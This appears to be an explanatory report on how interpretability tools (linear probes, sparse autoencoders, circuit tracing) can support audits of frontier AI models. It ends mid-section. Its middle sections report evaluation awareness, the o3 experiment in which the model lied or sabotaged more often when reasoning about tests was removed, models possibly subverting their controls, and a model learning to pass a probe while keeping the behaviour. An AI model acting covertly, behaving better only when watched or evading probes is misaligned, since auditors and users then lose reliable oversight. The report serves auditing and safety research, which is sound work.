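# What interpretability tools can and cannot show an auditor of a frontier AI model

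## How language models compute and how the three tools read them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the numbers inside it as well as its outputs. This report covers large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents. The most capable of these at any given time are called "frontier" models. An auditor with black-box access to a frontier model can send it prompts and grade the replies. White-box access adds the weights, the billions of fixed numbers that training produced, and the activations, the numbers the model computes afresh for each prompt.

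Auditors want to examine a model's internals because its replies can mislead. A model may score badly on a test of dangerous skills despite having them, or tell users whatever fits their beliefs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profits, lists both among the behaviours that testing from the outside may miss.

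This report deals mainly with linear probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing. All three tools work on activations, so it helps to know first where activations come from.

### From text to the next token

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a list of numbers, called the embedding, for each token. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running list of numbers kept for each token position. Each layer of the model takes its input from this list and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold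 tens of thousands in large ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several "heads" that run in parallel, and each head computes, for every position, a weighted average of vectors from that position and the ones before it. In "Marie grew up in Lyon, so she speaks", a head might carry something about Lyon forward to "speaks". The weights settle where the information comes from, and separate matrices settle what information the head copies. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the neurons, pushes the negative ones to zero or close to it, and multiplies the result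 back down to the original length. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing h for the residual stream as it enters the layer:

u = h + Attention(h)

h_next = u + MLP(u)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary (a step called "unembedding") and turns the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model uses the final position because attention at each position can draw only on that position and earlier ones, so only the final position has access to the whole prompt.

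From here on, "activation" means the list of numbers at one layer for one token. For a prompt of a thousand tokens, Gaperon's residual stream alone contains 32 × 1,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million, unlabeled numbers. Studying them one at a time would not help much. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the 2,317th number in an activation to mean anything on its own.

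### Superposition, with three features in two dimensions

Interpretability researchers look for directions instead. A direction is an arrow in the space of activations, and the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results, measures how far an activation extends along it. Researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis, which assumes that a model represents a feature as a direction and the feature's strength as the distance along it. A feature is a concept or property that the model itself represents, though nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. A probe for one concept requires only that the concept have a direction, while a complete dictionary of directions requires a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which nearly everything in the model has one.

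Text contains far more things worth representing than an activation has numbers. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use very small networks to show how a model can store more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap a little. They call this superposition. It makes a model harder to read than it would be if each feature had its own dimension.

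Suppose a model has two numbers per token to represent three features: whether the text is in French, whether it contains computer code, and whether it concerns law. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with French at (1, 0), code at (−0.5, 0.87) and law at (−0.5, −0.87). The model stores several features at once by adding their directions. A later layer recovers a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero.

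| Features present | Activation | Dot products (French, code, law) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French, code and law | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5s in the top row are interference, which the ReLU removes without affecting the correct reading. When two features are present, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, so a French legal text containing code gives the same readings as a text with none of these properties.

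Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each feature occurs on one token in a hundred, independently of the others, a given pair occurs together on one token in ten thousand. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) generalizes this: the benefit of storing a feature grows in proportion to its frequency p, while the interference from two such features being active together grows with p squared. A model can therefore store many rare features with little interference. Large models also have many more than two dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

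Superposition makes it hard to infer from an activation which features are present and how strongly. In the example, the first number goes up for French and down for both code and law, so it reveals little on its own. The whole activation is ambiguous too. French and code at strength 1 each produce (0.5, 0.87), but so do French at 1.5, code at 1.5 and law at 0.5. Choosing between these readings requires an extra assumption, usually that few features are present at a time.

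### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A linear probe is a simple classifier for one property that the auditor has named in advance. The auditor runs labeled texts, such as true and false statements, through the model, saves the activations at one layer and fits a direction that separates the two groups. Logistic regression is a common way to fit the direction, and subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's is a cruder way. To classify a new text, the auditor takes the dot product of its activation and the direction, then compares the result with a threshold. For example, if each activation had three numbers, the direction could be (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and the threshold 0.5. The activation (1.2, 0.4, 0.9) would then score 0.96 − 0.20 + 0.27 = 1.03, and the probe would flag the statement as false. The activation (0.1, 0.6, 0.5) would score −0.07 and not be flagged.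 A lower threshold would catch more false statements but also flag more true ones.

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) stresses that the resulting accuracy depends on the probe and the labelled dataset as well as the model. Belinkov also describes a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed, which is to fit the same kind of probe to random labels and see how much worse it does. A probe that does almost as well on random labels has probably memorised its examples.

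A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list z of "latents", most of which are zero, and its decoder multiplies each active latent by that latent's direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction ĥ:

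z = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Researchers usually fix the decoder directions at length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the latents small and the directions long. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the dictionary might have 65,000 latents, with perhaps a hundred active on any one token. Researchers hope that each latent matches one feature of the model.

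The triangle shows what the penalty does. Suppose the activation is (0.5, 0.87), the dictionary contains the three correct directions, and λ = 0.1. Latents of (1, 1, 0) rebuild the activation perfectly at a loss of 0.20. Latents of (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) also rebuild it perfectly, but at a loss of 0.35, so the penalty favours the sparser set. However, latents of (0.9, 0.9, 0) have a lower loss of 0.19, made up of a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18. Minimising this loss therefore leaves some reconstruction error even when the dictionary is exactly right. Newer designs reduce this effect by penalising the number of active latents instead of their size, or by capping that number.

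Training does not label the latents, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a description such as "legal contracts". Sharkey and colleagues insist that such a description is a hypothesis. They are right, because the same procedure often yields a plausible description for a direction picked at random.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the form of circuit tracing developed at Anthropic. The method is meant to show, for one prompt and one output token, which latents influenced which others on the way to that output. It takes its latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the model's MLP layers.

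### Steering, ablation and whether the model uses what a tool finds

If a probe separates true statements from false ones without error, the activations contain enough information to tell the two apart. The probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses that information.

A probe can detect information that the model does not use. Suppose both numbers in a two-number activation go up when the text is in French, but every later layer gives the second number a weight of zero. A probe on the second number would be right every time, yet changing that number would have no effect on the output. A probe may also learn to detect something other than what the labels describe. If the false statements in the dataset happen to be longer than the true ones, the probe may be detecting length. Sharkey and colleagues raise a version of this problem that is especially awkward for an auditor, which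 is that a direction that is active when the model *recognises* deception in a text may be hard to tell from one that plays a part in the model's own deception.

The remedy is to intervene. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction d (of length one) to the activation while the model runs, and watches whether behaviour moves as expected:

h′ = h + α · d

The dose α needs some care, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) expresses it relative to the typical length of an activation at that layer, so that readers can judge whether a push was small or violent. Ablation removes a direction instead:

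h′ = h − (h · d) · d

If the model used the information along d, removing it should change the model's behaviour. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test this by fitting a probe for a property, projecting the probe's direction out of the activations, and repeating with new probes until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. They then measure how much worse the model performs its original task. Any damage to an activation may hurt performance, so they compare the result with removing the same number of random directions. The procedure may also remove other properties that correlate with the target, so they give the correct labels back to the model, retrain its final stage and check whether performance recovers.

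Interventions have weaknesses too. Because of superposition, removing one feature can unintentionally change the reading for another. Ablating French from the activation (0.5, 0.87) in the triangle leaves (0, 0.87), which lowers the reading for French to zero but raises the reading for code from 0.5 to 0.75. A null result is also hard to interpret. The intervention may have been too weak, or another component may have supplied the same information, which researchers call backup behaviour.

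A good probe can be a poor steering direction because some of its weights may serve only to cancel noise. Suppose the first number in an activation carries a signal for "false" plus some noise, and the second carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise. Steering along that probe would push the second number down, although it has nothing to do with falsehood. The natural direction to push is the difference between the group means, which here involves only the first number. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) treats the probe and the difference in means as the ends of a continuous range, in which the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best changes it. So an auditor cannot establish that the model uses a feature by studying the probe's weights. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026)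 also concludes that such a claim requires an intervention.

### Coverage, reliability and usefulness

It is easy to run together three things that an auditor might want from a tool.

Coverage is how much of the model's activity a tool accounts for. A probe covers one property at one layer. The usual measure for an SAE is the fraction of variance explained, which compares the squared reconstruction error with the total variance of the activations. An SAE can score high on this measure and still miss a rare feature, because a feature that is almost never active adds almost nothing to the variance. That feature may be the one the auditor is looking for.

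A finding is reliable if it is true and would hold up with a different set of texts, a second training run of the tool or an attempt to steer the model with it. A tool with very narrow coverage can still be reliable about the one thing it measures. Sharkey and colleagues propose testing any description of a model's insides by whether it makes good predictions about the model's behaviour.

A tool is useful if it helps someone do a real job better than the alternatives would. The same review sets the highest standard here, which is a fair comparison with other methods on real tasks that were not chosen to favor the tool. An SAE latent might track legal contracts faithfully and respond to steering exactly as expected from its label, yet still be of little use to an auditor who could have searched the text for the word "contract".

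## What audit proposals ask of the tools

Whether a tool is useful depends on what an auditor wants to establish. Most calls for internal access come from independent organisations that test frontier models. One is Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models. Another is AVERI, which launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework had 47 co-authors and defined four levels of audit assurance. Developers accept part of the case for outside testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents it as additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safety measures.

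Some of those claims are much harder to support than others. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is about what a model can do. It argues for deeper access partly to reduce false negatives, cases where evaluators miss a dangerous capability. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a joint proposal by Apollo Research and AVERI, is about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. To rule that out, an auditor has to learn how a model would behave when nobody is checking.

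### Evaluation awareness and the o3 experiment

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters to an auditor because some models behave better when they suspect a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in nine out of ten test runs, and takes a forbidden action in 10% of the runs it treats as real but never when it suspects a test. The auditor will see the action in 1% of test runs (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10%). Users' requests rarely look like tests, so users will see it in close to 10% of runs. Running more tests would make the auditor's 1% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to the rate users see.

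Reasoning models produce a chain of thought, a set of working notes, before the answer. These notes sometimes include speculation about whether the model is being tested. Apollo Research lists four models whose developers have reported this: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Muse Spark from Meta, and Opus 4.6 and 4.7 from Anthropic.

The evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested comes from a project Apollo ran with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) studies scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. The researchers edited the chain of thought of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and measured how often it took covert actions, such as lying or sabotage. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such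 reasoning.

Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the result is better evidence than a correlation between caution and mentions of tests would be. The two comparisons start from different baselines, so they do not combine into a single estimate of how much awareness matters. Suspicion made o3 act covertly less often, but it still did so in nearly a fifth of runs with the extra reasoning inserted. o3 is also well behind the models that auditors face in late 2026, so auditors should not expect the same percentages from those models.

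The edits also change only what o3 wrote in its chain of thought. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic has reported signs of this inside its Claude models. Reading the chain of thought will not reveal such cases, which is the main reason Apollo wants access to activations.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. One experiment on one model does not show that this is always true, but it is a sensible working assumption for an auditor, who cannot tell from the replies alone when it is false.

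### What Apollo and AVERI propose

The proposal would give outside evaluators at least the raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), versions of the model with fewer safety measures, and intermediate activations. With activations, an evaluator could run a probe for deception or test recognition even when the model's reply looks harmless.

Evaluators would also get "steerable endpoints", connections through which they can steer a model without holding its weights. Anthropic has suppressed directions related to evaluation awareness in two of its models and then checked whether they behaved worse. Apollo and AVERI want outsiders to be able to do the same wherever a developer has built such a method. This would extend the o3 experiment to evaluation awareness that never appears in what a model writes. The results would be harder to interpret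 because, with superposition, steering along one direction may disturb other features. An evaluator who sees more covert actions after steering therefore has to check that the steering did not simply damage the model, for example by steering equally hard in random directions.

The broadest request may be parity, which would give outside evaluators access functionally equivalent to whatever the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders do not need it or that an alternative works as well. If a company used no interpretability in its own evaluations, the parity rule would not entitle outsiders to any interpretability access, although the minimum list would still entitle them to activations.

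Much of the proposal's case for using activations depends on the premise that training suppresses a signal in the activations less easily than it suppresses bad outputs. The proposal gives no evidence for this premise, though it is plausible as long as developers train mainly on outputs. It would be much less plausible if a developer rewarded a model for passing a probe, because the model could learn to pass while keeping the behaviour the probe was meant to detect.

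### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and a Code of Practice sets out the details for companies that sign it. Apollo Research reads Appendix 3.4 of the Code as saying that adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. Gradients measure how much a small change in one of the model's internal numbers would change its output. Logits are the scores a model gives to each possible next token.

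For outside evaluators, the Code calls for "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what this means in practice. It may be best practice, the state of the art, or some more innovative process. They propose three access levels, which they believe correspond to those three standards:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
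|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with significant jumps in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or deployment decisions that depend on the results | More innovative |

Black-box access can include the raw chain of thought. Grey-box access adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the auditor's own data and a limited view of activations. White-box access also lets the auditor change activations and use gradients. An auditor with grey-box access could therefore fit a linear probe if the view included the right layer, and could train a sparse autoencoder if it also included enough activations. Steering and ablation require white-box access or an endpoint that lets the auditor make the same changes to activations.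 Circuit tracing also requires white-box access, because it has to follow influence through the model's weights.

The two proposals differ on white-box access. Charnock and colleagues place full white-box access under "more innovative" processes, which suggests that most audits would not use it. Apollo and AVERI want the EU to clarify what state-of-the-art access means, which they say includes steering wherever the developer has used steering itself. A probe can find information that the model never uses. An auditor who is allowed to read activations but not change them could therefore report that a model represents "this is a test", but could not show that this representation affects its behaviour.

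Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week may be enough to fit a probe on a ready-made dataset, but it leaves little time to train a sparse autoencoder, examine its latents and follow up the interesting ones with steering.

Developers can reasonably object that this access could expose their models. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and an attacker with activations and gradients might recover some of its parameters. Charnock and colleagues think a developer can reduce these risks by letting evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on its servers. They acknowledge that either arrangement takes staff time and consider this a real burden.

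### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, made clearer the terms that one developer would accept. OpenAI had agreed to let four organisations assess its models from inside the company: Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for safety risks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

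Apollo Research plans to investigate the broadest question, whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months on this. The team can send prompts to intermediate checkpoints and examine reasoning traces and rewards from training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

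METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for its results. OpenAI concedes in a footnote, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR said in its October proposal that outside researchers would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

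Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the review will run for six weeks from early December. Transluce will have access to raw chains of thought from a handful of models and will receive no payment beyond the cost of computing and facilities.

OpenAI describes only Goodfire's task as analysing model internals. The company sells interpretability technology, and its researchers will use their own platform to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a report from a Chinese technology site, adds that they will have access to internal signals from training and will focus on "model forensics", which means studying a model's computations to find problems that ordinary monitoring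 may miss. In September, Ai2, a research institute that releases open models, had already described related work in which Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes.

However, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will publish some of them, but the work is closer to a debugging service than to an audit, and thezvi likens it to contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. Goodfire stayed independent, which counts in its favour, but it still hopes to sell its technology to the developers whose models it would be assessing.

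Critics mostly compared the agreements with the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

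The critics are right that this falls short of what was promised. They complain more about people and documents than about activations, but auditors need people and documents to judge interpretability results too. An auditor who sees one reassuring probe result needs to know how many other probes the developer tried, and staff are more likely to mention that in a message to a colleague than in an official report.

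The limits on publication may matter even more to outsiders. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo may both say publicly how these restrictions affected their conclusions, but readers could still be unable to check those conclusions.

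### Four types of claim

Together, the proposals and agreements call for evidence on four types of claim: that a model has a certain property, that it lacks a certain property, that a monitor has a stated error rate, and that a model used a certain kind of reasoning in a given case.

The claim that a model recognises some of its tests is a claim of presence, so one well-confirmed finding is enough to establish it. The tool has to be reliable but does not need to cover much of the model. For example, an auditor might find a direction in the model's activations that is active during tests, suppress it and see the model's behaviour change.

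A claim that a property is absent requires coverage, because the property may be in whatever the tool leaves out. Apollo's pilot will assess three claims of this type: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, and that no model has attempted it during internal use. All three are narrower than the claim that a model has no tendency to subvert its controls. An auditor could support them from training records, tests and logs even if the model had a tendency that no situation had yet brought out.

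A claim about a monitor needs at least two numbers, the share of bad cases it misses and the share of innocent cases it flags, and a description of the material they apply to. METR has already stress-tested one of OpenAI's monitors and may assess more. Apollo's fourth claim, that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable, is also a claim of this kind, although it does not yet include a rate. An auditor can measure these rates without understanding how the model works. Finding enough genuine bad cases is harder, and they matter because a probe that catches lies staged by researchers may do worse on lies a model tells of its own accord.

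Questions about a model's reasoning in a particular case tend to come up after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. An investigator might want to know whether an agent misunderstood the limits on its task or understood them and went ahead anyway. The o3 experiment cannot answer this kind of question, because it shows how reasoning about tests changes the rate of covert action over many runs, and the investigator needs to explain a single run. An attribution graph is closer to what the investigator needs, but it covers only one output token, and an agent may produce many thousands of tokens during one incident.

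## How much of a model's activity sparse autoencoders account for

An auditor who wants to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to show that a model lacks some property has to know how much of the model's activity the SAE leaves out. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained or the loss recovered. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

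### Variance explained and loss recovered

Writing h for the activation, ĥ for the SAE's reconstruction and h̄ for the average activation over a dataset, the fraction of variance explained is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An SAE that always returned the average activation would explain 0% of the variance, and a perfect one would explain 100%. Because the measure squares the errors, moderate errors look small. If the average activation is zero and the SAE returns every activation shortened by 10%, it still explains 99% of the variance.

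This score weights each part of an activation by its size, whether or not later layers use it. To find out what the model loses, researchers "splice in" the SAE: they replace the activation with ĥ while the model runs and measure the model's loss on ordinary text. The loss here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then compare the result with the loss after setting the whole activation to zero:

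loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Suppose the model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 with the SAE spliced in and to 12 with the layer zeroed. The SAE recovers (12 − 2.2) / (12 − 2.0), or 98%, of the loss. Yet the spliced model is clearly weaker, because the rise from 2.0 to 2.2 lowers the typical probability it gives the correct token from 13.5% to 11.1%.

The score is high because the baseline is so bad. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers computed, and even a model that guessed evenly among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of only 11.5. An SAE that raised the loss to 4.0, where the model typically gives the correct next token a probability below 2%, would still score 80%.

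### The GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. It recovered 98.2% of the loss. They thought this figure was not very informative, for the reason above, so they estimated how much computing power it would take to train a language model with the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in. They found it would take 10% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4. Returns to computing power diminish, so a model trained with a tenth of it is much more than a tenth as good, but this is still a large drop for an SAE that scores 98.2%.

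Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active latents. A dictionary size that was adequate for GPT-4 may therefore be too small for a 2026 model.

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's production models. Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million working latents.

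Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a prompt that named it, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had a person check whether an automatically written description of any of them identified the concept. A borough whose latent ranked sixth or lower would have counted as missing, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

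Concepts that came up more often in text were much more likely to have a latent. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary with N working latents had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in N tokens. For the largest SAE, N was about 12 million. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents to have the same chance.

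This matters for audits because a model might use the concepts that most worry an auditor only in unusual situations. If the threshold depends on the SAE's training data rather than the model's, an auditor might be able to avoid the problem by training an SAE on text in which the relevant concepts are common. The researchers could not tell which dataset set the threshold because the two were so similar.

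### Scores since 2025

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a much broader set of SAEs that covers the whole Gemma 3 family of open models, up to 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million latents. They report the unexplained variance and the plain increase in loss (0.2 in the example above), which avoids the flattering baseline. They found that wider dictionaries and more active latents both improved reconstruction, but they caution that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

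Developers also use SAEs on models they do not release. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how Anthropic searches transcripts of worrying behaviour for latents worth investigating, but they give no variance scores. The practical difficulty is that even a short transcript can activate thousands of latents or more. In a preliminary experiment on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, they averaged the activations over each conversation turn before training the SAE. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the resulting latents as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. However, these latents were enough to pick the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for latents from an ordinary SAE. Latents can evidently summarise a conversation better while preserving less of its detail.

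Scores also vary widely within one model. On the task prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), SAEs for Gemma-2-2B left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. An auditor given a single figure for "the SAE" therefore needs to know which layer and what text it came from. When the same study splices the SAEs into the model, it adds the reconstruction error back, so the model gives exactly its original outputs. This is a legitimate way to study individual latents, but the unchanged outputs are not evidence that the SAEs captured what those outputs depend on.

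Even for one layer and one set of texts, the variance score can be badly inflated. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to a few enormous values that many models produce at certain token positions, often with little regard to what the text is about. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction as a result. SAEs rebuild that direction almost perfectly and get credit for it. If w is its share of the variance, then

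share unexplained outside the direction ≈ total share unexplained / (1 − w)

Suppose one direction holds 99% of the variance in a model's activity, and an SAE reconstructs all of that but only two-thirds of the remaining 1%. The SAE then explains 99.7% of the total variance while missing a third of the variance outside that direction. This is close to what happened with Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

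These SAEs had small dictionaries and were trained on only 5 million tokens, so larger ones would probably miss less. But Delisle and Tan also found the problem in published dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of activity outside the main direction is about 2.1 times the unexplained share of all activity, so an SAE with a score of 90% would leave about 21% of the activity outside that direction unexplained. Removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the remaining error by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

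### What the reconstruction error contains

If the error consisted only of features the dictionary had not yet learned, bigger dictionaries would eventually remove it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested this on SAEs for two families of open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

Researchers fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector h − ĥ from the original activation h. The part that the map predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. If a dictionary has no direction for law, its error on legal text will point along the missing direction, by an amount that depends on how strongly law is present. A linear map can predict that amount from the activation, so missing features should show up mostly as linear error.

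The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. As dictionaries grew with the number of active latents held fixed, the linear error shrank. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes. Larger SAEs also tended to make their biggest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

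Several further tests suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. A better method of choosing latents reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The differences between the two new SAEs are modest, and one pair of SAEs is not enough to establish what the nonlinear error is.

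When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. An auditor therefore cannot dismiss the nonlinear part as noise that has no effect on the model's performance.

Gao and colleagues had already found that their scaling curves fitted much better with a constant term, which represents error that would remain however large the dictionary became. They suggested that this error might come from other kinds of structure in the activations, or from unstructured noise. Both results are extrapolations from the dictionaries trained so far, and in some other layers the nonlinear error did fall a little as dictionaries grew. Allowing more latents to be active on each token also reduced it, but past some point this defeats the purpose of using an SAE. Still, an auditor should not assume that a sufficiently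 large dictionary would account for all of a model's activity.

### A certificate for SAE reconstructions

The scores so far are averages over a sample, without a stated margin of error. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (June 2026) proposed a framework that supplies one in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* They splice an SAE into one layer of a model and use the modified model to derive an upper bound on the original model's expected loss on new text. They regard the SAE as preserving enough of the model's predictive behaviour if the bound is low enough to be informative.

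Before testing, they run the SAE on a separate set of calibration texts and collect every latent that appears among the strongest on any token. This collection is the "pool". They then measure three quantities on N new texts:

- R, the loss of the spliced model when it may use only latents from the pool
- G, the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the spliced model without that restriction
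- m, the share of new texts that need a latent from outside the pool

With probability at least 1 − δ, the original model's expected loss is then no more than

R + G + Δm + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ) / 2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ) / 2N)

Δ is the width of the range of possible losses, which the framework keeps finite by mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, Δ is about 17 bits. The two square-root terms allow for sampling error and shrink as N grows.

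At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 test texts, the terms of the bound add up to 6.2 + 0.9 + 0.05 + 0.75 = 7.9 bits. The model's measured loss was 5.3 bits, and a model that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of 16.97 bits. The bound is informative by the framework's standard, which is only that it be lower than the loss from guessing. The bounds for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B also met this standard.

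Results for Llama-3-8B depended strongly on the layer:

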